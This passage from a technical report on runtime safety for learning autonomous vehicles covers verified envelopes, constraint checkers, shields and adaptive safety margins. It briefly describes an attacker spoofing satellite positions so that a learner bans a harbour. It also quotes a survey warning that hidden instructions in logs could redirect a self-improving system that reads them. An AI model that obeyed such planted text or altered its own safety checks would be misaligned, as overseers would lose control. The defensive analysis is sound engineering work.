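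Regulators also allow for a ship that has no safe state to enter. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, which took effect on 1 July according to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)* page. The text in the report of its Maritime Safety Committee provides for predefined fallback states and lists an alert for a ship that cannot enter one and has left its operational envelope, the limits of what the whole ship can handle.

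### False alarms and deceived sensors

When only people can loosen constraints, a restriction added by a false alarm stays in place until somebody removes it. A monitor that checks once a minute and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks would give about 1.4 false alarms a day, or 43 in a 30-day voyage. If each one adds a constraint, the ship could lose most of its useful behaviour without meeting any real danger.

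Small samples cause the same trouble. If a ship has been in a rare situation three times and one of them ended in a failure, a simple count gives a risk of one in three. SAVE can instead use a Bayesian estimate, which combines new observations with earlier evidence. If that evidence is equivalent to 97 uneventful encounters, the estimate is one in a hundred. But if the risk has risen to one in three, the earlier evidence delays the response. It therefore makes sense to impose a temporary restriction immediately, and a longer one only after more observations or a second type of sensor confirm the danger.

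An attacker could also exploit the rule. Christensen and colleagues list jamming (blocking) and spoofing (falsifying) of satellite navigation signals among the foreseeable failures of autonomous vessels. An attacker who cannot make a ship break its constraints might still feed it false positions until the learner bans the harbour entrance. The enforcement layer would not reject the new constraints, because each one is a permitted tightening. Checking positions against radar or cameras would make this harder, because the attacker would have to falsify those readings as well.

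### A protected minimum and expiry dates

Engineers can limit the damage a learned constraint can do by listing functions that it may not remove. For a ship, the list might include holding position, using the radio and steering away from an approaching vessel. For a drone, it might include reaching at least one landing site from anywhere on its route. Before accepting a new constraint, on-board software would check that the vehicle could still perform all the listed functions with the new constraint and all existing ones in force.

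Georgescu and colleagues' shield provides a useful standard for such a check. As long as the environment assumptions hold, the shield leaves at least one permitted action in every reachable state, and the system can still achieve its recurring goals from there, though the shield doesn't force it to pursue them. A learner held to this standard could not ban the mine pump outright, because the controller would then have no permitted action when the water rose.

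A protected function can become dangerous. If the drone's last remaining landing site floods, the check would reject a correct ban on landing there. The software should then report the conflict and start a fallback that engineers chose in advance, instead of discarding the warning. Sometimes no action satisfies all the rules. If methane and high water occur together, the rules require the pump to both run and stay off, and tightening them further cannot help. Someone has to decide, preferably before deployment, which requirement takes priority.

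Learned constraints can also have expiry dates. A restriction that a learner adds because of heavy traffic might lapse after six hours unless new observations renew it. Strictly speaking, this is automatic loosening, but it only restores rules that people have already approved. Nor can it strand the vehicle outside its safe set. If W is the safe set under the original constraints and W′ is the safe set with the learned constraint added, then:

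W′ ⊆ W

Any behaviour that always obeys the stricter rules also obeys the original ones, but only if nothing else about the vehicle or its surroundings has changed. A restriction for weak brakes should end only after a brake test or when a person decides to lift it. It should not lapse after six hours, because the brakes will still be weak.

Waiting for evidence that a constraint is no longer needed may not work, because the constraint can prevent the vehicle from collecting that evidence. A rover that bans slopes above 15 degrees gathers no more data about them. The ban will stay in place until someone on Earth removes it, unless it expires or allows an occasional cautious trial on a slope where a slip would do no harm.

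## Can on-board learning loosen a constraint and keep the proof?

Suppose a jammed wheel caused the rover's slip and has since come free. A learner that can only tighten constraints must keep the ban on steep slopes until someone on Earth lifts it. If the learner could lift the ban itself, the rover would lose less time, but the inclusion argument for tightening would no longer apply, because loosening adds runs to the mission profile.

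The design-time proof, however, does not depend on the mission profile, because engineers proved the requirement for the whole verified envelope. The envelope is usually much larger than the profile, so a learner can add behaviour to the profile without leaving the envelope. This suggests a two-layer design, with the verified envelope as an outer layer that stays fixed throughout the mission and the mission profile as an inner layer that the learner may tighten or loosen. A small trusted checker program compares each proposed profile with the envelope and rejects any that permits something the envelope forbids.

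### A vehicle that learns to drive faster

Consider a delivery vehicle that can always brake at 1 m/s² or better and reacts within 0.5 seconds. To stop from a speed of v metres per second, it needs at most this many metres:

v²/2 + 0.5v

At 5 m/s, this comes to 15 metres. The formula is a special case of a condition in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), which uses a theorem prover to show that a robot obeying the condition never hits a stationary obstacle. The general condition has extra terms for a robot that speeds up before it reacts. These terms disappear for a vehicle already at its top speed.

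Suppose engineers have verified an envelope with a top speed of 5 m/s and a clearance of at least 20 metres, where clearance is the distance from an obstacle at which the vehicle must start stopping. Even from top speed, the vehicle then stops at least 5 metres short of the obstacle. The operators choose a more cautious profile for the current mission, and the learner later proposes two changes.

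| Profile | Top speed | Clearance | Distance needed to stop | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' original choice | 2 m/s | 40 m | 3 m | Accept |
| Learner's first proposal | 3.5 m/s | 25 m | 7.9 m | Accept |
| Learner's second proposal | 3.5 m/s | 15 m | 7.9 m | Reject |

The first proposal passes because 3.5 is at most 5 and 25 is at least 20. The second fails because 15 is less than 20, even though a vehicle moving at 3.5 m/s would stop in about half that distance. The checker only makes two comparisons and doesn't calculate stopping distances, so it is easy to verify but rejects some changes that would be safe.

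A vehicle that satisfies the original profile also satisfies the first proposal, so it can switch to it at any moment. Returning to the original profile when an obstacle is 30 metres away is harder and needs the same checks as any other mid-mission change.

### Why the proof still holds

Let E be the set of moves that the envelope permits, where each move is a state together with a command that the vehicle may carry out in that state. The design-time proof shows that every run that uses only moves in E satisfies the requirement φ, as long as the environment assumptions A hold. Let P₀ be the profile at launch and P₁, P₂ and so on the profiles that the checker later accepts. The checker ensures that:

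Pₖ ⊆ E for every k

At each step, the enforcement layer permits only moves in the current profile, all of which are in E. The whole run therefore uses only moves in E, however often the profile has changed, so the original proof covers it. As with tightening, nobody has to verify the learner.

The checker has to compare moves, because comparing complete runs can miss a violation. Suppose a spacecraft may fire at most two of its three thrusters during a mission. One profile permits thrusters 1 and 2, and a later profile permits 2 and 3. Every run under either profile alone satisfies the rule, but a run that starts under the first and continues under the second can fire all three. To prevent this, each state in the envelope must record which thrusters have already fired. Firing thruster 3 after 1 and 2 is then a move outside the envelope, and the checker rejects any profile that permits it.

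*Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) includes a more general theorem, in which both the certified region and the model of the world can change at every step. The system stays safe if the current model includes everything that could really happen next, the controller takes only certified actions, and each new region contains the state the system has reached.

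Strauss and Mitsch (2023) applied similar reasoning to cars in *Slow Down, Move Over*. They proved that a car following another in the same lane will not hit it if both obey a set of driving rules. At a safe distance, the rules permit any acceleration within the car's limits. If the gap is too small, the following car has to brake at or above a minimum rate. The proof also covers any controller whose choices all fall within these rules, so Strauss and Mitsch could derive specific controllers from the rules and compile them into Python. In their work, people show before deployment that a controller stays within the rules, whereas the two-layer design needs software to do this on board.

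Containment protects only the properties that engineers proved for all runs of the envelope. A profile inside the envelope can still cause a deadlock or remove the only route to safe mode, so each new profile also needs the tests for narrowing.

### What the argument assumes

The argument has three premises:

- The learner cannot write to the envelope, the checker or the enforcement layer.
- The environment assumptions hold.
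- Every switch from one profile to the next is safe.

The first premise depends on software design. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, that the process producing the improvements must not be able to change the safety requirements. They warn that hidden instructions in logs or other outside text could redirect a system that reads them, so such text must never be allowed to change the requirements. They also advise against using one learned model both to propose actions and to judge their safety, because the same prediction error could affect both.

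Protecting the checker helps little if its code is wrong. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) addresses this problem for Copilot, a language for writing run-time monitors. The evidence in the system's safety case includes a proof that the compiled C program matches the monitor's specification.

The second premise is more fragile, because no software can make the world match the model. The delivery vehicle's proof assumes that obstacles stay still. Stopping from 5 m/s takes up to 5.5 seconds, and a person walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s would cover 8.25 metres in that time. The vehicle would need 23.25 metres of clearance to stop before reaching the person, so 20 metres would not be enough. The envelope also offers no protection if the brakes can no longer slow the vehicle by at least 1 m/s².

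Monitors can at least detect some of these mismatches. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives monitors from a verified model and proves them correct. A ModelPlex monitor checks the controller, as an ordinary Simplex monitor does, and also checks whether the vehicle's measured motion agrees with the model.

### Learning inside a certified region

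Collins Aerospace and its partners worked on parts of this design in Assured Autonomy, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Their goals included constraining how learning components adapt at run time. In their first demonstration, which used a Boeing platform for taxiing aircraft, a run-time monitor intervened after a simulated defect in a learning component. The demonstration tested protection against a faulty learning component but did not test one that changes constraints.

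Four methods from 2026 come closer to the question, though none implements the whole design. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) protects old safe behaviour while a neural network learns a new task. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* describes AutoSafe, and *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* describes LILAC+. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text.

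| Method | What learning changes | Guarantee | Basis of the guarantee | Hardware tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAdapt | The policy | No unsafe choices on the original task | A complete list of unsafe actions in a finite world | None |
| AutoSafe | The policy and how early a fallback intervenes | The fallback can keep the system in a fixed region | A linear model of the machine | A cart that balances a pole |
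| LILAC+ | Constraint thresholds | Each action obeys the current constraints | Estimates of present and future conditions | None |
| Wu and colleagues | The choice of rules and the list of rules | None | Tests on labelled scenes | Two demonstrations with a robot |

SafeAdapt applies containment to the neural network. Engineers label every action that could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. Software then calculates a range for each of the network's parameters, the numbers that learning adjusts. If every parameter stays within its range, the network's preferred action is safe in every state where an unsafe action exists. After each learning step, the software moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit. This range check is as simple as the delivery vehicle's, but it covers every parameter instead of two settings.

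To calculate the ranges, the software needs a test that works for many possible networks at once. It uses the total probability that a network gives to the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability exceeds M/(M + 1), the most probable action must be safe. For example, if two safe actions have a total probability above 2/3, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, while every unsafe action is below 1/3. Some safe networks fail this test, so the certified ranges are narrower than they could be. The proof also holds only if the system always takes its most probable action.

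Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds, with ten training runs in each. In one, an agent learns to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then learns a second layout with the holes in different places. After ordinary retraining, 10% of its trips on the first layout were safe, compared with 60% after retraining with a common method that discourages forgetting and 100% with SafeAdapt. The agent learned the second layout equally well with all three methods.

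The guarantee covers only the first layout, and the agent can still fall into holes on the second. A vehicle trained this way would keep the safe behaviour it learned for the old site, but the proof would not cover a new one. The method also requires a finite list of states, which a vehicle with continuously varying speed and position doesn't have.

AutoSafe works with continuous motion. Like the system tested on the modified F-16, it mixes the learned command with one from a fallback controller. The fallback's share, λ, depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside a certified region and 0 at its edge:

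λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The learner can set p anywhere from 1 to 25. Halfway to the edge, the fallback's share is 38% if p is 1 and almost zero if p is 25. At the edge, the share is 100% for every value of p. The learner can therefore loosen the inner rule by delaying the fallback, but cannot stop the fallback from taking over at the edge.

Engineers calculate the certified region from a linear model, which approximates the real machine. In simulation, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot each averaged one safety violation per training run when the fallback took full control only at the edge of the region. This fell to zero when the fallback took full control further inside the region, at a margin of 0.5. The extra margin probably compensated for differences between the linear model and the simulated machines, and for the effect of updating commands only at intervals.

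In the hardware test, which was simpler, a small on-board computer controlled a real cart-pole system 50 times a second while a separate workstation updated the policy. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, the system operated safely and improved over three training runs.

The paper also includes two simulated examples with changing constraints. As obstacles move, software uses a formula to reshape the certified region instead of calculating a new region. The cart-pole followed a moving target between two moving obstacles without violating a constraint, and a quadcopter flew around an obstacle to reach its goal. In both examples, the obstacles determined the new constraints, and the learner had to adapt to them.

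### Adapting the constraints themselves

The test case for LILAC+ is a simulated car joining a motorway. The software detects and predicts traffic density, how aggressively other drivers behave and sensor noise. It uses these to set limits such as the minimum gap ahead and the minimum time to a collision.

The system also has a safety budget, which is the total safety cost it may incur on a trip. In the simplest version, the limit for the next step, τ, is the remaining budget B divided by the number of remaining steps N:

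τ = B/N

With a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, the limit is 0.1 per step. If the system uses none of the budget over the next 50 steps, the limit rises to 0.2. The system has loosened its own constraint because it has been driving safely, though the next stretch of road may be no safer. The version used in the experiments reduces the limit when it predicts more danger.

In the hardest traffic conditions, a car without constraints averaged about 165 violations. Fixed constraints reduced this to 4.76, and the adaptive ones to 1.55. The adaptive system's reward, which measures how well it did the driving task, was 8% lower than with fixed constraints. These averages come from 30 simulated runs.

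The formal guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. If a permitted action or a workable fallback exists, the car's action will satisfy the current constraints, which follows almost directly from how the enforcement layer works. Whether those constraints are adequate depends on the estimates of traffic and sensor noise. In the experiments, the software read the current conditions from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them, and an overly optimistic estimate could reduce the required gap too far. A verified minimum gap that the learner cannot change would limit the damage.

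*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) presents ACoFi, a method that adjusts when a learned fallback policy takes over. It guarantees a limit on the average rate of actions that a learned safety function classifies as unsafe. Individual unsafe actions can still occur, and the learned function might misclassify some of them. Containment in a verified envelope, by contrast, rules out every violation of the proved property as long as the proof's premises hold.

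### Choosing constraints with language models

Wu and colleagues' robot handles objects on a table and has a list of safety rules in ordinary language. A small learned model selects the rules that apply to the task and the scene, and a vision-language model plans the robot's actions. A second vision-language model, the inspector, checks the plan. If the plan fails the check, the inspector adds missing rules and removes those it classifies as inappropriate, and the robot plans again. After three failures, the robot asks a person for help.

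A separate language model reviews the inspector's corrections and selects which ones the system may learn from. The system retrains the rule selector and the inspector on the approved corrections and adds any new rules to the list. Since the inspector can remove rules, the system can loosen its own constraints. The only evidence that it does so safely comes from tests.

On 150 unfamiliar combinations of task and scene, the selector found 37% of the rules that applied, and it chose exactly the right set for only four of them. The best inspector judged 97.7% of 390 plans correctly. When it correctly rejected a plan, its full correction matched the expected one 67% of the time.

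Wu and colleagues also tested whether the system improved as it learned from 50 scenes, in five groups of ten. People judged the final plans safe and complete in 30% of scenes in the first group, then 40%, 20%, 20% and 50%. The difference between the first and last groups is only two scenes. The team also showed two examples on a real robot. In one, the robot moved a pair of scissors out of the way before picking up a roll of tape. They state that their system does not replace formal verification.

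Small risks add up over repeated constraint changes, as they do over the steps of a single run. Zhou and colleagues bound the total risk by adding up the bounds for each round of learning. If tests show that each change carries a risk of at most 0.1%, the bound for 200 changes is 20%. A containment check doesn't accumulate risk, because one proof covers every profile in the envelope.

A language model could still propose profiles in a two-layer design. If it suggested 3.5 m/s and 25 metres, the checker would make the same two comparisons. But the checker could not compare a rule such as "keep liquids away from electronics" with an envelope defined by speed and distance. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier system, Safety Chip, that translates such rules into temporal logic. Software can compare the resulting formula with an envelope that describes the same objects, but confirming that the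 formula keeps the rule's original meaning requires tests or human review.

### Can an envelope be both useful and verifiable?

A useful envelope has to cover conditions the mission has not yet encountered, and each added condition can make the proof harder or the limits more restrictive. If engineers raise the delivery vehicle's top speed to 15 m/s so it can use roads, it needs up to 120 metres to stop. An envelope with a single minimum clearance would then require at least 120 metres at every speed, and the vehicle could hardly move inside a warehouse.

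Engineers could instead prove something weaker, such as that the vehicle never hits anything at more than 2 m/s. The learner would then have plenty of freedom, but the vehicle could still injure someone in a collision below that speed. The main objection to the two-layer design is that an envelope broad enough to be useful may be either too hard to verify or too weak to protect anyone.

For motion, a formula can solve much of this problem. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* treats braking power, reaction time and other limits as symbols, so one proof covers all their permitted values. The delivery vehicle's envelope could likewise require a clearance that depends on the profile's top speed, v:

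clearance ≥ v²/2 + 0.5v + 5

This gives 8 metres at 2 m/s, 12.9 metres at 3.5 m/s, 20 metres at 5 m/s and 125 metres at 15 m/s. The checker could now accept the second proposal, which has a clearance of 15 metres at 3.5 m/s. The envelope is broader, but the vehicle still stops at least 5 metres from any stationary obstacle. No formula this simple describes how well a camera recognises a pedestrian.

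Another option is to prepare, in advance, several models of how the machine might move. The safety filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) ranks a fixed set of such models by how well they predicted recent motion, and allows only commands that are safe under the most plausible ones. A tolerance setting determines how many models it uses, from only the best one to all of them. Using fewer models loosens the constraints on the machine. The guarantee holds only if the set includes an adequate model and the filter can always find a safe command.

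Like verified envelopes, learned safety classifiers offer guarantees only within a limited domain. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares a formal verifier with a learned classifier that decides which updates are safe. The classifier's guarantee applies only to situations like those in its training data, and even there it is approximate, whereas the verifier's guarantee is exact within its stated domain. That exactness is a good reason to prefer a verifier where one is available, but it doesn't show that the verifier's domain is large enough for a real mission.

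Engineers can measure how much freedom an envelope leaves. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) proposes judging a verified certificate by the size of the region in which its guarantee holds. In the AutoSafe experiments, leaving less freedom lowered the task score. The simulated quadcopter scored 741 without a violation when the fallback took full control at a margin of 0.5. When the fallback was in control everywhere, the quadcopter was just as safe but scored only 10. SafeAdapt's certified ranges can also become too narrow for larger networks, and its theorem does not guarantee that any network within them can do the new task.

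An envelope can also be too weak because it leaves out the reason for a constraint. Suppose the operators chose a top speed of 2 m/s because the route passes a school. The proof concerns only stationary obstacles, so the checker would let the learner raise the limit to 3.5 m/s. To prevent this, the operators have to mark the limit as one the learner may not change, and the checker has to reject any proposal that changes it.

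## What can be guaranteed when an event breaks the model's assumptions?

The delivery vehicle's envelope assumes that its brakes can always slow it by at least 1 m/s². Suppose they normally slow it by 1.6 m/s², and an oil spill on the floor reduces this to 1.1 m/s². The model covers the spill even though nobody planned for it, because the proof holds for every deceleration of 1 m/s² or more. The vehicle can still drive at 5 m/s with 20 metres of clearance.

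If a leak of brake fluid reduces the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the model is false. Stopping from 5 m/s now takes 27.5 metres:

5²/(2 × 0.5) + 0.5 × 5 = 27.5

A vehicle that starts to stop 20 metres from a wall hits it at about 2.7 m/s, even though it has obeyed every rule in the envelope and the checker would accept its profile. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to this vehicle, so staying inside the old envelope does not guarantee safety.

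On-board software could lower the speed limit. With a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², the vehicle can stop within 20 metres from about 4.2 m/s or less. But if the true deceleration is 0.4 m/s², stopping from 4.2 m/s takes just over 24 metres, and the vehicle hits the wall at 1.8 m/s. The limit should have been 3.8 m/s. A new guarantee therefore needs a new assumption about the brakes and evidence that it is true.

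### Detecting a false assumption

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), states that most proofs about vehicles assume that the system has the positions of all relevant objects, that engineers have listed everything other vehicles and people might do, and that the model correctly predicts how actions affect position and speed. The paper recommends checking such assumptions continually at run time.

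For the brakes, a monitor can compare the commanded deceleration with the measured one. Suppose the vehicle brakes fully and its speed sensor reads 5.0 m/s, then 4.5 m/s one second later. If each reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the true deceleration is between 0.3 and 0.7 m/s². This is below 1 m/s², so the assumption is certainly false. A safe speed limit has to use the lower end of the range, which gives 3.3 m/s.

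This monitor collects no evidence while the vehicle travels at a constant speed, so a leak could go undetected until an emergency. A brake test at the start of each trip would reveal an existing leak but not one that starts later. Monitors also check only the assumptions that engineers wrote down. Leahy and colleagues point out that nobody can model an unknown aspect of the environment.

They also call for methods that distinguish a system outside its operating envelope from one whose model of that envelope is wrong. A car designed for dry roads might brake poorly because it is on ice or because its brakes are worn. It should leave the road or stop if it is on ice, but if its brakes are worn it needs a different model even on a dry road. Ordinary run-time monitors can detect the weak braking in both cases but do not identify its cause.

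Detection can also come too late. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) simulated a service robot with an obstacle moving towards it. They had verified that the robot would be stationary at the moment of any collision, as long as the obstacle moved no faster than 0.2 m/s. If a faster obstacle came within a set distance, a monitor made the robot brake.

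The monitor kept the robot safe in some conditions that the original proof did not cover, but collisions still occurred when the obstacle was too fast or the reaction distance was too short. The reaction distance has to allow for how far the obstacle moves while the robot brakes. Once the obstacle exceeds the assumed speed limit, engineers have no maximum speed from which to calculate that distance.

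Even when a monitor detects the fault in time, detection does not determine what the system should do next. The main responses offer different kinds of guarantee.

| Response | What it guarantees | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Learn ranges for event rates and check plans against them | The calculated risk stays within its limit for every rate in the ranges | The true rates are in the ranges |
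| Carry several models and discard those that observations contradict | Every run is safe | One of the models is accurate throughout |
| Prove safety with symbols for unknown values, then learn bounds on those values | The whole run is safe with at least a stated probability | The world fits the specification, including its initial bounds |
| Adjust a safety margin after each prediction | The long-run rate of violations stays within a limit | A command that satisfies the margin always exists |
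| Switch to a weaker requirement prepared in advance | Every run meets the weaker requirement | The model for that requirement is accurate |

### Learning a range and checking all of it

Some assumptions concern how often an event happens. *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns ranges for these rates, whereas SAVE uses a single estimate of each probability.

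The test case is a simulated underwater robot that inspects six chains anchoring floating wind turbines. If marine growth hides a chain, the robot can clean it with a water jet. Each attempt may succeed, fail or cause catastrophic damage. The probability of such damage during the mission must not exceed 5%, and the expected energy use must not exceed the energy left in the battery. Within these limits, the robot should clean as many chains as possible.

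For events that happen repeatedly, such as failed attempts, the estimated rate is:

λ = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Here n is the number of failures in t hours of observation, λ₀ is the failure rate that engineers expected beforehand, and t₀ is the weight of that expectation in hours of observation. Engineers can rarely justify exact values for λ₀ and t₀, so they give a range for each. The software then calculates the lowest and highest possible λ.

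Suppose engineers expect 1 to 2 failures per 100 hours and give this expectation a weight of 100 to 200 hours. The robot then fails three times in 50 hours, a rate of 6 per 100 hours. The formula gives a range of 2 to 3.3 per 100 hours. If the true rate is 6, it lies outside the range.

The theorem guarantees that the range contains the estimate for every permitted combination of λ₀ and t₀. It doesn't guarantee that the range contains the true rate, or give a probability that it does. More observations eventually correct a wrong expectation, but this takes longer if the expectation has a large weight.

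Catastrophic damage needs a separate formula because engineers hope never to observe it. They supply only partial knowledge, such as 50% confidence that the rate is at most one event in 5,000 hours. In the simplest version of the formula, the upper limit on the rate settles at one event in 2,500 hours, however long the robot goes without an accident.

A model checker next calculates the range of risk for each plan. For example, if the damage rate is between 1 and 4 events per 1,000 hours of cleaning, a plan with ten hours of cleaning has a risk of 1% to 3.9%, which is within the 5% limit. If the upper rate were 6 per 1,000 hours, the risk could reach 5.8%, and the software would reject the plan.

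In the simulated mission, all the plans were acceptable when the robot first tried to clean the third chain. The first two attempts failed. After each failure, the software recalculated the ranges and the remaining energy, and fewer plans were acceptable. The third attempt succeeded.

The software compared 64 plans at the first chain and 32 at the second, and the number kept halving as the mission progressed. Model checking took almost all the computing time. A mission with many more chains could therefore take too long to check on board.

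A long record without failures delays the response to a sudden fault, as it does with SAVE's Bayesian estimates. Zhao and colleagues suggest using separate software to detect such changes and recalibrate the estimator.

### Revising the model and its proof

A fault or unexpected event can also make the structure of a model wrong, for instance if an obstacle the model treats as stationary starts to move. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) introduced updates that change a model, its controller and its safety proof together.

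One update replaces the symbol for braking power with a measured value throughout the model and the proof. Another lets an obstacle move in a circle and requires the vehicle to keep clear of the whole circle. Calculating new models and proofs takes a lot of computing, so engineers can do it most easily before deployment. The vehicle then carries a set of verified models. At each step, the on-board software:

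1. Removes every model that conflicts with the latest observation.
2. Permits only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.
3. Lets the learning component choose among those actions.

Suppose the delivery vehicle carries three braking models, with decelerations of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 m/s². At first, the model with the weakest brakes determines the speed limit, which is 3.8 m/s for a clearance of 20 metres. If a brake test shows a deceleration of 0.6 m/s², the software removes the other two models and the limit rises to 4.6 m/s. One version of the algorithm favours safe actions that help to rule out models, as this test does.

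Fulton and Platzer prove that every state in every run is safe if one of the models is accurate. The guarantee is not probabilistic, but it depends entirely on the original set of models. If the true deceleration is 0.5 m/s², an exact test contradicts all three models. The published algorithm permits an action if every remaining model permits it. With no models left, every action meets this condition, so the software stops restricting the vehicle. A practical system would need a separate rule for this case, such as switching to a fallback controller.

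The algorithm also never restores a model it has removed. If the brakes weaken to 0.4 m/s² after the test, the vehicle no longer has the model it needs. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires one model to be accurate for the whole run.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that had to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. An unknown factor that varied between episodes but stayed constant during each one changed how strongly the car responded to commands. Over 1,000 episodes, the method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method designed for a single model. This supports the theorem when its conditions hold, but the test did not include a fault that began partway through an episode.

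Fulton and colleagues proposed in 2019 that, after a wrong prediction, a system should find the cause, build a new model and synthesise new control logic with its own proof. In exploratory experiments with an Atari game, a system that learned the effects of its own actions produced better safety constraints than its designers' original assumptions did.

A proof built on board, like the original, holds only if its assumptions are true. Software could measure a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² and correctly prove that 4.2 m/s is safe for that value, but the vehicle would still hit the wall if the true value were 0.4. The vehicle also needs somewhere safe to wait while the software builds the proof. Engineers would have to verify the re-verification software too, as Leahy and colleagues note.

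### Leaving the unknown values in the proof

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), engineers write the proof before the mission, using symbols for the unknown values. During the mission, software only has to learn bounds on those values, so nothing new has to be proved at run time.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. A commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, the train can always slow down by at least:

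θ_low × B − φ_high

Here θ_low is a lower bound on θ and φ_high is an upper bound on φ. The design-time proof covers every value of these bounds that satisfies the stated conditions. As measurements improve the bounds, the train may brake later.

Measurements contain errors, so any learned bound might be wrong. Engineers set a total allowance ε for the probability of failure, typically around one in a million, and each update of a bound uses up part of it. The theorem guarantees that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the world fits the specification. Once the allowance is used up, the bounds stop changing, but the guarantee still holds.

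The delivery vehicle shows what this costs in speed. Suppose each measurement of deceleration has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the average of n independent measurements is 0.5. If the software uses the whole one-in-a-million allowance on one update, the lower bound is:

0.5 − 4.75 × 0.1/√n

With one measurement, the bound is only 0.025 m/s², and the speed limit for a clearance of 20 metres is about 1 m/s. The limit rises to 3.8 m/s with 25 measurements and 4.0 m/s with 100.

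The software must choose which measurements to combine before their values can influence the choice. Otherwise, it could measure many times and keep only the most favourable results, which would invalidate the stated probability. The software also must not reuse a measurement in a later control step.

The initial bounds have to be true. The software replaces a bound only when it calculates a tighter one, so learning can make the shield more permissive but never stricter. If the specification starts with a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², no measurement can lower that bound to 0.5 m/s². Engineers would have to start from a pessimistic value, such as 0.02 m/s², and let the software raise it.

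For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover brakes that fail after the software has learned a higher bound. Feng and colleagues can handle some changing quantities, such as the slope of a railway track, if engineers know the maximum change per metre. The bound from a measurement then weakens as the train moves away from where the measurement was taken. A similar allowance might cover gradual brake wear, but a burst brake hose would exceed it.

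### Adjusting a margin after each error

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a safety margin according to how often recent predictions were wrong, and it does not require an accurate model of the vehicle. ACoFi, the learned safety filter mentioned earlier, uses this technique.

Suppose software predicts how far the vehicle will be from a limit after its next command. It permits the command only if this predicted distance is at least as large as a margin, which it takes from past prediction errors. A setting δ determines the margin. If δ is 0.1, the margin covers 90% of past errors. After each step, the software updates δ:

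new δ = δ + γ(α − e)

The term e is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and γ is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each success raises δ by 0.005, which tends to narrow the margin, and each miss lowers δ by 0.045, which widens it. One miss in ten steps keeps δ stable, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10%, even if the brakes have changed.

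The standard method makes the same adjustment after a harmless miss as after a disastrous one. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace e with:

e(1 + βc)

The severity score c is 0 if the system stayed within its limits and rises to 1 for the most severe violation. β sets how strongly severity affects the margin. If β is 10, the worst violation lowers δ by 0.545 instead of 0.045. In the long run, violations occur in at most a fraction α of steps, and c averages at most α/β per step. With α = 0.1 and β = 10, these bounds are 10% and 0.01.

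The tests used four simulated control problems, each lasting 10,000 steps, in which the system could perform better by breaking its limits. The results for Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must climb out of a valley, show the difference between the two methods.

| Target limit α | Violation rate, standard method | Violation rate, cost-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.37% | 4.85% |
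| 10% | 5.98% | 1.53% |
| 1% | 0.89% | 0.30% |

The cost-aware method also reduced the average cost of violations, but its task performance was slightly worse. In another problem, both methods broke the limits when the system's behaviour changed. The cost-aware method recovered after one violation, while the standard method had ten over the same period.

The guarantee assumes that some command always satisfies the current margin. Wu and colleagues suggest a recovery action, such as emergency braking, to ensure this. Emergency braking would not help the delivery vehicle, because its brakes are faulty.

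### Why a long-run rate cannot protect one decision

Even the 1.53% rate amounts to about 153 violations in 10,000 steps. This may be acceptable if each violation means that a component briefly gets slightly too warm, but not if a violation could send the rover over a cliff. The fall could happen in the first few steps, and there would be no later steps to bring the average down.

The cost-aware method also has a bound for shorter runs. With α = 0.1, β = 10, γ = 0.05 and a starting δ of 0.1, the number of violations in the first T steps can be at most:

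0.1T + 12.9

The bound allows up to 1,012 violations in 10,000 steps and 22 in the first 100. For the first 14 steps, it allows a violation at every step. It therefore gives no protection for a decision the system makes only once, such as when to fire a lander's descent engine.

An irreversible decision needs either a proof that covers every run or a bound on the probability of failure over the whole mission. Feng and colleagues provide such a bound, as long as their assumptions hold. A conformal method could still adjust less critical margins on the same vehicle, while a separate layer enforces the limits that the vehicle must never break.

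### Weaker requirements prepared in advance

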